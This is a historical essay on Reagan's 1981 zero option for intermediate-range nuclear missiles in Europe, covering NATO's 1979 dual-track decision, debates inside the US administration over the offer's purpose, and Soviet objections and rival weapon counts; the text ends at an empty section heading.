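# Reagan's 1981 zero option and offers to trade a rival's deployed weapons for one's own planned ones

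## The missiles in Europe and NATO's 1979 decision

The zero option was an American proposal of November 1981 to rid the United States and the Soviet Union of one class of nuclear missile. President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel 572 missiles that the United States planned to station in Western Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled about 600 that it already had. The Soviet government refused, and the first American missiles arrived in late 1983. In December 1987 the two governments signed a treaty to eliminate the missiles on both sides.

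Soviet officials called the offer one-sided because it would trade weapons they had already deployed for weapons the United States only planned to deploy. The same question of fairness arises with proposals to cap artificial intelligence systems that the United States, the leading state in that field, has not yet built. Judging the missile case requires knowing what each side had in 1981 and how firm the American plan was when Reagan made the offer.

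### Missiles, launchers and warheads

An intermediate-range missile is a ground-launched missile that can reach between 1,000 and 5,500 km. Fired from the western Soviet Union, a missile at the upper end of that band could strike anywhere in Western Europe but not the mainland United States. An American missile of the same class, fired from West Germany, could land on Soviet territory. Equal ranges therefore meant unequal things to the two superpowers, and geography accounts for a good deal of the argument that followed. (The names vary in documents of the time. American officials spoke of intermediate-range nuclear forces, or INF, Soviet officials of medium-range weapons, and NATO in 1979 of long-range theatre nuclear forces.)

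Much of the quarrel over numbers came from people counting different things. A launcher is the silo or vehicle that fires a missile, and a warhead is the nuclear explosive the missile carries. One launcher can fire more than one missile if the crew has a reload, and one missile can carry several warheads to separate targets. In *U.S.-Soviet Negotiations to Limit Intermediate-Range Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the US Congress, Gellner (1982) quotes an American official who put the newest Soviet missile force at 315 launchers with 945 warheads in mid-1982. A single reload for each launcher would have doubled the warhead count.

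The State Department's count for late 1981 was 250 of the new SS-20 missiles and 350 older SS-4s and SS-5s. Gellner describes the five missile types in the dispute as follows, with ranges converted here from miles.

| Missile | Range | Warheads on each missile | Basing | Position in late 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-4 | about 1,600 km | one, of one megaton | fixed sites | 350 in place, together with the SS-5 |
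| SS-5 | about 3,500 km | one, of one megaton | fixed sites | counted with the SS-4 |
| SS-20 | about 4,800 km | three, of 150 kilotons each | mobile | 250 in place and rising |
| Pershing II | about 1,600 km | one | mobile | 108 planned |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | about 2,400 km | one | mobile | 464 planned |

The trade that Reagan proposed was nearly even in missiles, at 600 Soviet for 572 American, but about two for one in warheads. The table's figures give 1,100 Soviet warheads, and the State Department used a round 1,200. When the Soviet Union replaced an SS-4 with an SS-20, it tripled the number of warheads but cut their total explosive power by more than half, which allowed Soviet officials to describe the change as a reduction. They published a total of 496 missiles for the three types, which left out some of the SS-20s in Asia. American officials counted those too, partly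 because the Soviet army could drive them west.

The SS-4 and SS-5 were old by then. The Soviet Union had begun to install them in the late 1950s and had about 700 at the peak. It could expect them to miss by a mile or more, and they stood at fixed sites that NATO could find and target. The SS-20, which began to replace them in 1977, travelled on a vehicle and could leave its base in a crisis. Estimates of its typical miss ranged from about 130 to 370 metres. That accuracy let designers use smaller warheads, and Gellner thought Soviet commanders might be more willing to fire a weapon that could destroy a military target without flattening the surrounding district.

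Why Soviet leaders wanted the SS-20 is less certain. Burr (2009), in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, a collection of declassified American documents, notes that nobody has yet documented the Soviet decision to build it. In later interviews, a Soviet missile tester described it as a replacement for obsolete equipment, while a general claimed that it let Moscow hold all of Europe hostage, though Burr suspects the general was exaggerating in hindsight. The same general admitted that Soviet planners had not foreseen some of the consequences of deploying it. In August 1979, State Department analyst Arva Floyd had taken a view close to the tester's, arguing that Soviet planners saw the SS-20 as a backup means of destroying NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe if a conventional air offensive failed to do so.

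### Why the SS-20 unsettled West European governments

The United States had promised to defend its European allies, if necessary with long-range nuclear weapons based at home and at sea. That promise was easiest to believe while American forces were well ahead. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had matched the United States in intercontinental weapons, so a president who fired at Soviet territory on Europe's behalf had to expect retaliation against American cities. West German officials in particular doubted that every president would accept that risk. They feared a weakening of what strategists called "coupling", the link between a war in Europe and the American arsenal.

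The SS-20 made this abstract worry concrete. Soviet forces could now hit any West European capital accurately from their own soil, with missiles that NATO would struggle to find. NATO had no equivalent land-based missile. As Mentzer explains in a history of Pershing testing, the original Pershing in West Germany had a range of 740 km and reached only the western parts of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. To strike deeper, NATO's land-based forces relied on aging British and American bombers. European governments worried that Soviet leaders might exploit the gap between these forces and the intercontinental missiles in the United States. According to Gellner, they feared invasion less than pressure, because a Soviet Union that looked stronger in Europe might extract political concessions without attacking.

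West Germany felt this most. In 1978, State Department officials remarked on its odd position as the most important military power in Europe but one that had renounced nuclear weapons of its own. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had added to the pressure on President Jimmy Carter's administration with a speech in October 1977. Until then, the administration had not seen a need for new missiles.

Not everybody accepted the German diagnosis. British diplomats told their American colleagues in October 1978 that Bonn had overreacted, although they favoured new missiles anyway for the sake of confidence. When an American official told a West German delegation that month that perceptions had changed but the strategic situation had not, Walter Stützle of the defence ministry answered that reality had changed. Gellner questions why a president would be more willing to fire a missile from West Germany than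 one from North Dakota if both would bring the same Soviet retaliation on the United States. Europeans usually replied that deterrence works on the adversary's mind, and that Soviet leaders would find missiles in Europe harder to disregard.

This left NATO with two reasons for wanting missiles: to answer the SS-20 and to repair the link with the American arsenal. A trade that eliminated the SS-20s would remove only the first reason. NATO would still need the missiles for the second, since the Soviet Union would keep its intercontinental forces.

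### The decision of 12 December 1979

NATO's foreign and defence ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979, without France, and approved two measures known as the "dual-track decision". The United States would station 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, all with single warheads, and would at the same time propose talks to the Soviet Union on limiting such weapons (NATO, 1979).

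The Pershing II was the faster of the two American missiles. It was a ballistic missile, a rocket that climbs steeply and then falls on its target, and it could hit Soviet territory within about eight minutes of launch. The cruise missile was essentially a small pilotless jet. At roughly 600 miles an hour, it would have needed two and a half hours to cover its full range, but it flew low enough to avoid much of the Soviet radar. Gellner judged that the Pershing II worried Soviet officials more because it left them almost no time to react. He also thought that 108 of them were far too few to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, and most Soviet intercontinental missile silos were out of their range.

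The total of 572 was deliberate. NATO's planning group wanted more than a token force, so that Soviet leaders would take it seriously in both war and negotiation, but it did not want to match the Soviet force. Burr, following the historian Raymond Garthoff, argues that an equal number might have implied that the two sides could fight a nuclear war inside Europe without the American arsenal, the idea NATO was trying to dispel. Some American officials would have preferred considerably more than 572, for fighting a war rather than deterring one.

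Ministers also promised to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads from Europe and to fit the 572 new ones within the reduced total. This was a smaller concession than it looked, because the warheads being withdrawn were outmoded and the Pentagon had wanted to be rid of them for years.

The ministers wanted the talks between the two superpowers to begin with land-based missiles, set equal ceilings and equal rights, and allow adequate verification. They added that NATO would reexamine its requirements in light of concrete results. This allowed for a smaller deployment or, in principle, none, although officials at the time generally assumed that NATO would deploy some of the missiles.

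Each track was meant partly to make the other possible. State Department officials wrote in 1978 that the West German government needed arms control as a "cover" for accepting new missiles. Without an offer to negotiate, the Dutch and Belgian governments would have had even more trouble at home. The missiles were supposed to give Soviet leaders a reason to bargain, but NATO governments knew that this incentive was weak. The United States conceded in a statement prepared for the allies in November 1978 that NATO's position would at first rest on programmes that had not yet come to fruition. British diplomats concluded that NATO should settle its military needs before negotiating. They suspected that talks would supply "an excuse not to go ahead" with the missiles.

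### How far the plan had gone by November 1981

By the time of Reagan's offer, the programme had funding, a timetable and a destination for every missile. In its annual report of January 1981, the Department of Defense said both weapons were in engineering development. It expected the first units in Europe in late 1983, the last Pershing IIs by 1985 and the last cruise missiles by 1988. In fiscal year 1980 the department spent $214 million on the two missiles, nearly all of it on research and testing. For fiscal year 1982, which began seven weeks before Reagan's speech, it proposed $772 million, including $565 million for procurement.

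NATO had also divided the missiles among five countries. West Germany was to take all 108 Pershing IIs and 96 cruise missiles, Britain 160 cruise missiles, Italy 112, and Belgium and the Netherlands 48 each. This division met West Germany's condition that it would accept new missiles on its soil only if other allies did too.

The missiles NATO planned to deploy were still unproven in 1981. The General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, warned in *Most Critical Testing Still Lies Ahead for Missiles in Theater Nuclear Modernization* (1981) that the Army had fired too few Pershing IIs to know whether the missile would perform by its deployment date. Because development and production overlapped heavily, the Army would be buying missiles while engineers were still finding faults. The cruise missile had not yet had a realistic operational test, and its test schedule had just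 slipped. When Time magazine set out the terms of Reagan's offer in November 1981, it noted that the Soviet missiles were in place and NATO's were still in testing.

The auditors had reason to worry about the Pershing II, which had not yet made a full test flight when Reagan offered to cancel it in 1981. The Army launched the first missile in its main series of test flights from Cape Canaveral on 22 July 1982, eight months after the offer. It flew well for 17 seconds and then began to break up, and an officer detonated it, according to Time's *missile misfire*. Electrical faults stopped two further attempts on the ground that November. Time's *After three failures, Pershing II is on target* records that the missile eventually worked.

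The larger doubt was political. Belgium and the Netherlands had endorsed the decision without committing themselves to take any missiles. The Belgian government said it would accept its share after six months if talks had made no progress, and the Dutch government gave itself two years to decide. Shortly before the Brussels meeting, the Dutch ambassador had suggested that NATO approve production and leave deployment for later. David Aaron, who spoke for the White House, replied that the administration could not ask Congress to pay for missiles that no ally had agreed to receive. American funding therefore depended on the consent of European governments, which faced a protest movement that drew huge crowds.

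Soviet leaders could read in the newspapers about Western opposition to the planned missiles. Many Western observers, Gellner reports, thought the missiles made a poor bargaining chip (a weapon valued for what a rival would give up to stop it), since NATO was offering to cancel missiles that its own voters might block anyway in exchange for Soviet missiles that already existed. Gellner was less dismissive. Crews were preparing sites in Britain and Italy by the summer of 1982, and Soviet officials treated the coming missiles as a grave threat. Still, he thought domestic resistance could defeat the whole deployment, and NATO had no plan for placing the missiles elsewhere if a host country refused its share.

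## The offer of November 1981 and the dispute over its purpose

Reagan announced the offer at the National Press Club in Washington on 18 November 1981, twelve days before American and Soviet negotiators were to meet in Geneva. He said the United States was "prepared to cancel its deployment" of Pershing IIs and ground-launched cruise missiles if the Soviet Union would dismantle its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s, according to the text in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan’s Zero Option* (2013).

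Reagan spent much of the speech arguing that the Soviet Union had upset the balance. In six years, he said, it had deployed 750 warheads on accurate mobile missiles, while the United States had deployed no new intermediate-range missiles and had withdrawn 1,000 warheads from Europe. He put the Soviet advantage at about six to one. That ratio must have included other kinds of weapons, since by his own account the United States had no missiles comparable to the Soviet ones. He also promised that his negotiators would listen to Soviet proposals.

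Reagan had settled the terms two days earlier in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 15* (1981), which set out the American position for the first round of talks. Negotiators were to seek "global, equal and verifiable levels of weapons". "Global" meant that the SS-20s in Asia would have to be eliminated too. The directive also offered the prospect of later limits on other nuclear weapons.

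American agencies had already agreed to keep British and French forces and all sea-based weapons out of the talks, and to discuss aircraft only to rebut Soviet claims about the balance, according to the CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981), a briefing memorandum for the agency's director. With those exclusions, the proposed trade was as follows.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
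|---|---|---|
| Would destroy | about 250 SS-20s and 350 SS-4s and SS-5s | nothing |
| Would cancel | further SS-20s, including 81 launchers for bases under construction | 108 Pershing IIs and 464 cruise missiles |
| Would keep | intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, aircraft, and about 120 launchers for the shorter-range SS-12/22 | intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, aircraft, and the original short-range Pershings; its British and French allies would keep their own nuclear forces |

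Both sides would have ended up with no missiles of this class, but only the Soviet Union would have had to destroy any. The United States would have lost the money it had spent on development and any benefit the missiles might have brought NATO once deployed.

### From a European idea to a Pentagon proposal

Europeans raised the idea before the Americans did. In 1979 the Dutch government wanted NATO to signal that an arms control agreement could lead it to cancel the whole deployment. According to Barton's study of British policy, *“The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies”?*, the British and American governments refused because they feared this would weaken the case for the missiles. A classified paper that accompanied the dual-track decision gave the aim as equal ceilings at the lowest possible level and described complete elimination as "highly unlikely".

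The idea met a political need in West Germany, where the peace movement became a mass phenomenon in late 1980 and had many supporters in both governing parties. Schmidt threatened to resign in May 1981 if his own party turned against the missiles. According to Geiger, in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, Schmidt and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, tried to weaken the protests by urging a zero option on Washington, the other allies and Moscow throughout 1981. The conservative opposition in Bonn dismissed it as wishful thinking by politicians who wanted to avoid the missiles, but changed its position after Reagan endorsed it.

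West German diplomats were warier than their chancellor. One of them told British colleagues in July that Soviet propagandists could easily twist the slogan into a demand for zero NATO missiles that ignored the SS-20s. A month later the West German government decided that it could not avoid the phrase, but it preferred a version called "zero plus", in which NATO would name elimination as its ultimate goal and say that it would also consider equal numbers above zero. By October most of the allies had accepted this. British officials went along reluctantly, after the Americans assured them that Britain's nuclear force would stay out of the talks.

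The new administration first had to decide whether to negotiate. Secretary of State Alexander Haig, a former NATO commander, told the National Security Council on 30 April 1981 that European leaders could not keep public support for the missiles without a date for talks. The Defense Department wanted studies of the threat first. Reagan saw little difference between the two positions and settled on talks by the end of the year, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting.

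The Pentagon then surprised the diplomats by adopting the zero option itself. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who had fought earlier arms treaties as a Senate aide, dropped the "plus" and, Time reported in 1983, extended the demand to every SS-20 in the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger took the proposal to the president.

In *National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Richard Allen (1981), then national security adviser, sent senior officials an October memorandum that explains the Pentagon's reasoning in some detail. According to the memorandum, the allies would not accept the missiles unless the United States negotiated, but a modest agreement might be worse than none because European governments would use it as an excuse to cancel the deployment. A particular concern in the memorandum was a Soviet offer to cut the 250 SS-20s to 150 if NATO deployed nothing.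 Allies might call that a success, which would leave NATO with no missiles and no will to build any.

The proposal's author chose zero because it was simple enough to appeal to the European public and would make the Soviet government justify its missiles. A ban was also easier to verify than any other limit. Under a limit of, say, 100 launchers, inspectors would have to work out how many spare missiles the Soviet army had hidden for reloading, whereas under a ban a single missile would be proof of cheating.

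### The State Department's alternative and Haig's objection

Haig and Richard Burt, who ran the State Department's political-military bureau, wanted to open by proposing reductions to the lowest possible equal level. Zero would be the preferred result, but American negotiators could tell the Soviets from the outset that they would consider equal ceilings up to the planned 572. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supported them, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff sided with Weinberger.

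According to Time, Haig and Burt meant equality in warheads. At the upper limit, 572 single-warhead American missiles would have matched about 190 SS-20s with three warheads each. The Soviet Union could have kept roughly three-quarters of its SS-20s if it scrapped the older missiles. It would have destroyed much less than under the zero option, but it would have faced American missiles a few minutes' flight from its territory. Soviet leaders might not have preferred this.

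Haig opposed the Pentagon plan. On 12 November he warned Reagan that "asking for the moon" could be turned against the United States, as quoted in the historian Susan Colbourn's essay for McCormick, Evans and colleagues' *Reconsidering Alexander Haig* (2022). He also objected that zero was not negotiable. He thought people would suspect a propaganda exercise or, worse, a cover for building more weapons, as Wittner records in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. In his memoir *Caveat* (1984), he wrote that Moscow was not going to scrap a force it already had in return for an American promise not to deploy one.

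He was right about the immediate Soviet answer but too gloomy about opinion in Western Europe, at least at first. Time described the early reaction there as relief and applause, and even the leader of Britain's Labour Party, who opposed American missiles on British soil, conceded that the proposal had some merit. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, welcomed it within hours, although she had expressed misgivings the day before. Her officials had been confident that zero plus would win out and learned of Reagan's choice only on the day of the speech.

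Reagan explained his decision in his memoirs as a bargaining tactic. He wrote that he saw merit in Haig's flexible opening, but that his years as a union negotiator had taught him never to show his "hole card in advance". By this account, he and Haig differed over when to reveal that the United States might settle for less.

### Whether the offer was meant to fail

Thomas Graham, a lawyer at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency who joined the Geneva delegation, gave a much harsher explanation. He said the administration adopted zero because it believed Moscow would never accept, and that the real aim was to make the negotiations fail so that deployment could go ahead. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, said only that some of the proposal's designers expected a refusal, which would allow the missiles to be deployed, and that he knew this at first hand. Wittner quotes both men and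 largely accepts their view.

Graham misremembered some details in his 2001 interview, which appears in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016). He says the Soviet Union had 1,200 SS-20s, nearly five times the true number, and places the speech at Reagan's old college in Illinois. But documents from 1981 support much of what he says about the Pentagon. The October memorandum described a long stalemate as "most conducive to progress" on the missiles, provided the Soviets had first refused a popular American proposal. Weinberger told the National Security Council on 13 October that the Soviets would "certainly reject" zero and that the Europeans would then have no alternative to the missiles.

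The CIA memorandum of 10 November reported a general consensus, which the official options paper left out, that no conceivable agreement was both negotiable with Moscow and in the American interest. Political aims therefore came first: keeping allied governments behind the deployment and persuading the public that Soviet intransigence was to blame for the lack of an agreement. If that report was accurate, officials also expected the State Department's equal-ceilings plan to fail. Haig wanted a more respectable failure, or at least one that the allies could defend more easily at home.

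Perle's views fit Graham's account less well than his reputation suggests. The same CIA memorandum reports that he believed allied governments would ultimately refuse the missiles. He also thought the programme made little military sense as it stood and that missiles launched from ships or submarines would be more effective. He therefore had less reason than most to sabotage talks to get Pershing IIs deployed. Barton thinks Perle saw a chance to call the Soviet bluff and to trap the allies into deployment if the talks failed, and was not much troubled by the possibility that the Soviets would accept.

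Weinberger was more troubled at first. Perle recalled that his superior was initially "afraid that the Soviets would accept it", which would have required the United States to give up its missiles. By October Weinberger was arguing that the United States would benefit either way, because Soviet leaders would take the blame if they refused and the United States would recover the balance it had lost if they agreed. He plainly expected them to refuse.

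The claim that the offer was meant to sabotage the talks is hardest to support in Reagan's case. Colbourn attributes his choice of the zero option to a real, if peculiar, dislike of nuclear weapons and to his views on bargaining. In January 1982 he wrote in his diary that he had told his negotiators that "even 1 nuclear missile in Europe was too many". He added that if anyone walked away from the table, it would have to be the Soviets. The diary entry is stronger evidence of his motives than his later statements because he had no audience to persuade. It also shows that he cared a good deal about who would be blamed if the talks failed.

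Paul Nitze, the American negotiator, did not expect to end at zero but considered it a good opening position. He had been a delegate to the strategic arms talks from 1969 until he resigned in 1974, and had wanted to open them the same way, with a demand that Moscow might well reject outright. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of James Graham Wilson's biography of Nitze, describes a lunch at which he told the Soviet ambassador that he hoped for an agreement by February. The ambassador could not believe that Reagan was serious. The following summer Nitze privately worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart, which is evidence against the view that the delegation was sent to Geneva to fail.

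Some people in Washington did want such a delegation. Peter Swiers, who worked on the State Department's side of the preparations, remembered that the negotiators' original instructions, which Perle played a major part in drafting, were to present the proposal and go home if Moscow turned it down. Somebody then added a phrase about listening to the Soviet side. Wittner points out that Reagan's directive contained no fallback position, and the directive names no number above zero. But its reference to equal levels was loose enough to allow such a number, and Reagan had publicly promised to consider Soviet proposals. He reminded interviewers of this promise in March 1983, according to the Reagan Library's *Remarks in an Interview With Six Journalists* (1983).

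There is little dispute that the zero option was partly a response to antinuclear feeling. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner notes that other officials denied designing it to be rejected, but that all of them, including Reagan and Perle, connected it with that feeling. Reagan wrote that the proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". Robert McFarlane, a later national security adviser, said the most plausible way to argue for the missiles was to show a willingness to give them up. Burt joked to Mary Kaldor, a peace activist, that the administration had got the idea from her movement's banners.

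This evidence supports MacEachin's claim better than Graham's. Some of the designers expected a refusal and saw advantages in it. But one can say that the administration as a whole proposed zero in order to fail only by ignoring the president who chose it and the negotiator who took it to Geneva. Reagan also turned down a harsher version. Weinberger had wanted to require the Soviet Union to dismantle its SS-12/22 missiles too, against the advice of the Joint Chiefs and the other agencies. The CIA's arms control staff warned that neither allies nor critics would regard that as a serious proposal. An administration that wanted only a refusal would have had little reason to leave those missiles out.

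### Fairness as a separate question

The fairness of the terms does not depend on whether Weinberger hoped for a refusal or Reagan made the offer sincerely. Haig's complaint that zero was "not negotiable" does not settle the question either, because he was predicting Moscow's response, and governments sometimes refuse fair offers.

One argument that the offer was fair is that it would have set the same limit for both sides. Another is that the American missiles were a response to the SS-20 and would not be needed if the Soviet Union withdrew it. Time reported that Reagan went further and thought the Soviet Union should be penalized for having moved dangerously ahead in military power. The magazine added that many experts did not agree that it was ahead.

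How balanced the offer looks depends on the starting date. Starting from November 1981, the Soviet Union would have given up 600 missiles and the United States none. The terms look more balanced if the comparison starts in the mid-1970s, before the SS-20, but they still went beyond undoing the Soviet build-up, because Moscow would also have lost the SS-4s and SS-5s it had kept in place for two decades. The CIA's arms control staff counted this as a merit, writing that the trade would leave the United States better placed than it had been before the SS-20 arrived.

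British officials saw a loss for the West that this reckoning left out. Michael Quinlan, the leading thinker on deterrence at the Ministry of Defence, believed that NATO needed missiles of this range whether or not the SS-20 existed, and that cancelling them would therefore have been a real sacrifice.

The October memorandum called zero morally and militarily right, but conceded that nobody could expect Moscow to dismantle deployed missiles in exchange for "paper airplanes". Soviet leaders would do it only if they feared that the American missiles were coming. In the autumn of 1981 Perle himself doubted that those missiles would be deployed.

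## The Soviet objection and Moscow's counter-offers, 1981 to 1983

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev rejected the trade before Reagan had formally proposed it. In an interview with the West German magazine Der Spiegel in early November 1981, he said American officials wanted the talks to cover only Soviet missiles, which Moscow would dismantle "in return" for missiles that the United States was merely planning to deploy. He said no country that cared about its people's security would accept such terms.

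TASS, the official Soviet news agency, replied to Reagan's speech within a day. It called the offer a "mere propaganda ploy" and Reagan's six-to-one ratio "absolutely fantastic", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets pour scorn on Reagan call* (1981). TASS complained that the Soviet Union would lose its existing defences in Europe while American aircraft and submarines, and British and French bombers, stayed where they were.

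Brezhnev repeated the charge at a dinner in Bonn on 23 November. He told his West German hosts that the American proposal turned "upside down the very notion of fairness and reciprocity" and amounted to a demand that the Soviet Union disarm unilaterally. Yuri Andropov, who succeeded him a year later, took the same position in his first weeks in office. Time quoted him as saying, "Let no one expect unilateral disarmament from us."

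These statements combined several complaints. Some were well founded, and one was really an argument against the American missiles rather than the zero option.

### Existing missiles for planned ones

Brezhnev set out the objection more fully in a private letter of 22 February 1982 to Willy Brandt, the former chancellor who led West Germany's Social Democrats. (The Wilson Center's archive lists it as *Letter by the General Secretary of the CC of the CPSU, Gorbachev*, but Brezhnev signed it.) He correctly described the terms, writing that the Soviet Union would have to scrap all its missiles of this class while NATO would not destroy a single missile or aircraft.

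He also had a sharper point about the SS-4s and SS-5s. Western politicians said that the SS-20 had upset the balance, so they had evidently seen no imbalance when the Soviet Union had only the older missiles, and more of them. He therefore saw no reason to scrap those too. Gellner's possible answer is that the older missiles had seemed less dangerous while the United States was ahead in intercontinental weapons, and looked more threatening once that lead had gone. That is a reason to want them removed, but it has little to do with the SS-20.

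Western governments replied that the Soviet Union had created the problem. Haig made this argument to Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in June 1982. According to the American record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said NATO had long tolerated Soviet advantages of three to one in tanks and four to one in artillery because it was ahead in nuclear weapons, and that the SS-20 had ended that lead. He also said, wrongly, that the Soviet Union had not removed its older missiles. It had withdrawn more than half of them, but the number of warheads had still risen from about 700 at the older missiles' peak. By March 1982, according to British government figures in Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, the Soviet Union had 300 older missiles and 300 SS-20s, with 1,200 warheads between them.

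The Soviet force was also growing during the talks. The State Department counted 250 SS-20s when Reagan spoke, the White House 300 four months later, and Burt 315 at the end of June. Moscow had claimed a balance in both 1979 and 1981, and American officials asked how both claims could be true when it had added some 350 SS-20 warheads in between. Brezhnev pointed to the lower explosive power of the SS-20's warheads, but that did not answer Western worries about the missile's accuracy and mobility.

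Another Western reply was that the American missiles would soon be deployed. The New Zealand newspaper Press (1981) reported that Schmidt told Brezhnev in Bonn that West Germany would deploy them in 1983 unless the Geneva talks produced an agreement. The complaint about trading real missiles for planned ones was therefore accurate in 1981, but would no longer be accurate in about two years if NATO governments kept to their timetable.

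The Soviet government also did not object in principle to making the larger cut. Brezhnev boasted to Der Spiegel that the Soviet Union had agreed to give up 254 launchers and bombers, a larger cut than the American one, so that both sides would have equal numbers under SALT II, the 1979 treaty on intercontinental weapons that the United States never ratified. Eugene Rostow, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, similarly described the zero option as "unequal reductions to achieve equal results". Gellner thought the precedent gave Rostow only slight support, because Soviet consent would depend on the whole pattern of concessions. In SALT II the two governments had also agreed on which weapons to count, which they were nowhere near doing in 1981.

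### The rival counts

Moscow counted 986 medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe for NATO and 975 for the Soviet Union. Washington counted 560 American weapons and 3,825 Soviet ones, and Reagan's ratio came from those numbers. The figures below, which Gellner compiled from newspaper reports and government publications, show what each side included in its count.

| | Soviet count | American count |
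|---|---|---|
| American aircraft | 555 | 560 |
| Original Pershings, American and West German | 180 | left out |
| British missiles and bombers | 122 | left out |
| French missiles and bombers | 131 | left out |
| **NATO total** | **988** (published as 986) | **560** |
| SS-4s, SS-5s and SS-20s | 496 | 600 |
| Shorter-range SS-12/22s | left out | 100 |
| Submarine missiles | 18 | 30 |
| Medium-range bombers | 461 | 395 |
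| Fighter-bombers | left out | 2,700 |
| **Soviet total** | **975** | **3,825** |

Most of the gap comes from the 2,700 Soviet fighter-bombers. Without them, the American ratio drops from nearly 7:1 to 2:1. Adding the British and French weapons to NATO's side brings it down to 1.4:1. If the original Pershings are then added and the SS-12/22s left out, the totals are 1,025 and 993, the parity Brezhnev claimed. The two governments largely agreed on the number of American aircraft but disagreed about which other weapons to count.

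Both lists were self-serving. The State Department included the Soviet fighter-bombers because they resembled the American F-4, which Moscow had counted on NATO's side. That was consistent, but Gellner found that American officials seemed to have counted every Soviet aircraft of certain nuclear-capable types and only some of their own. Many of these aircraft might have carried only conventional bombs in a war. Moscow counted the original Pershing although its range was below the 1,000 km minimum in the Soviet definition. Gellner suspected that Moscow had included it in place of the Pershing II.

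The Soviet claim of parity also depended on counting American F-4s but not the most similar Soviet aircraft. Leaving out both would give 1,125 Soviet weapons to 295 American ones, or to 548 Western ones with British and French forces included. Time reported that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, an independent research institute in London, put the Soviet advantage over NATO at about three to one. Simple totals also could not account for quality. Time complained that the Soviet tally counted Britain's elderly Vulcan bombers the same as the Backfire, one of the best aircraft in the Soviet air force.

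### What the offer left out

By the Soviet count, the zero option would have cut the Soviet Union's 975 weapons by 496 missiles, leaving 479 against NATO's 986. This is why Brezhnev said in Bonn that Reagan wanted to change a ratio of one to one into two to one. He told Brandt that accepting the offer would leave the Soviet Union worse off than letting NATO deploy. The Soviet figures support this, because adding 572 missiles to NATO's 986 weapons would have given it an advantage of only 1.6 to one.

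The argument fails if one rejects the count, but the British and French forces were a real difficulty for NATO. Both countries were allies of the United States and had missiles that could hit the Soviet Union. Brezhnev wanted the negotiators to take these weapons into account, though he did not ask Britain and France to disarm or even to join the talks. He pointed out that both were planning missiles with more warheads. Rostow told Congress that the United States would neither include these forces nor compensate for them, because it could not bargain over other countries' weapons. Gellner thought it reasonable to acknowledge a Soviet interest in having the forces counted somewhere. He wrote that NATO would have to deal with them at some point if it wanted an agreement that recognised both sides' security.

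The complaint about aircraft was weaker. The zero option would not have limited NATO's bombers, but it would also have let the Soviet Union keep about 400 medium-range bombers and a much larger number of fighter-bombers. TASS's claim that the country would be defenceless was plainly untrue.

Moscow had a better argument about China. Gellner cited reports that about a third of the SS-20s were aimed at China and that another third, in western Siberia, could be aimed at either China or Europe. China had perhaps a hundred or more missiles that could reach Soviet territory and would have kept all of them. Brezhnev called it absurd to include Soviet missiles in Asia in a bargain about Europe. American officials answered that SS-20s were mobile and that those in Asia threatened American allies there. Gellner noted that Moscow could use the same reasoning to demand limits on every American aircraft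 that could fly to Europe. He did not think it reasonable to expect the Soviet government to give up its missiles facing China without getting anything from China in return.

### Eight minutes' warning

Gromyko told Haig that the United States had in effect moved a launching pad for strategic weapons to Europe and now wanted to enlarge it. He also cited flight time. According to a Soviet argument reported in Time's *Diplomacy* (1981), leaders in Moscow still had time to use the hot line to ask whether an attack was real or a mistake, but the Pershing II's eight-minute flight would take that time away. Brezhnev reminded Der Spiegel's readers that two decades earlier Washington had seen a few dozen Soviet missiles in Cuba as a mortal threat.

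Haig did not dispute the point about flight time, but replied that the SS-20 also looked like a strategic weapon to anyone in Paris, London or Bonn. The Soviet fear was reasonable even though 108 missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. Soviet analysts worried that the Pershing II could open a larger attack by destroying command posts and communications. The planned number was also not necessarily final, as Gellner reports that some American officials wanted to deploy more than 108 if the talks failed.

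But all this was an argument against deploying the Pershing II, and the zero option would have prevented that. The more Soviet leaders feared the missile, the more its cancellation was worth to them. Paul Warnke, a prominent arms control advocate who had run the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Carter, supported the zero option in March 1982 because he thought Soviet leaders feared the American missiles enough to settle at or near zero.

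The argument about warning time also weakened the Soviet case based on weapon totals. Brezhnev's totals counted a Pershing II the same as a Vulcan bomber. If the missile was as dangerous as Gromyko maintained, those totals could not show that Moscow would be better off letting NATO deploy.

### Whether either side could go back on the trade

Another objection to such a trade is that the two concessions are not equally permanent. Any missiles the Soviet army destroyed would be gone, but the United States would still have its designs and engineers after cancelling its deployment and could start again.

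The difference was smaller in practice than this suggests. The Soviet Union was still producing SS-20s and could have built replacements. The United States would have needed the host governments' consent a second time, and the protest movement would already have seen the missiles cancelled once. American officials believed that Soviet leaders understood this. A paper from early 1983, in the Reagan Library's *Propaganda, Communication, Media, etc*, predicted that Moscow would seek to postpone the deployment because Soviet leaders thought a postponed deployment would never take place. The paper argued against postponement and quoted no Soviet source for this belief. But if it was right, Soviet leaders had little reason to fear that NATO would revive a programme it had formally given up.

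The cuts Moscow proposed were not especially permanent either. In Bonn, Brezhnev offered to reduce Soviet medium-range weapons "by hundreds", but The Spectator (1981) took this to mean that he would remove missiles without dismantling them. A plan that TASS published in February 1982 made destruction the main method of reduction but also allowed each side to withdraw some weapons behind an agreed line, from which mobile missiles could return.

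### Phased cuts to 300

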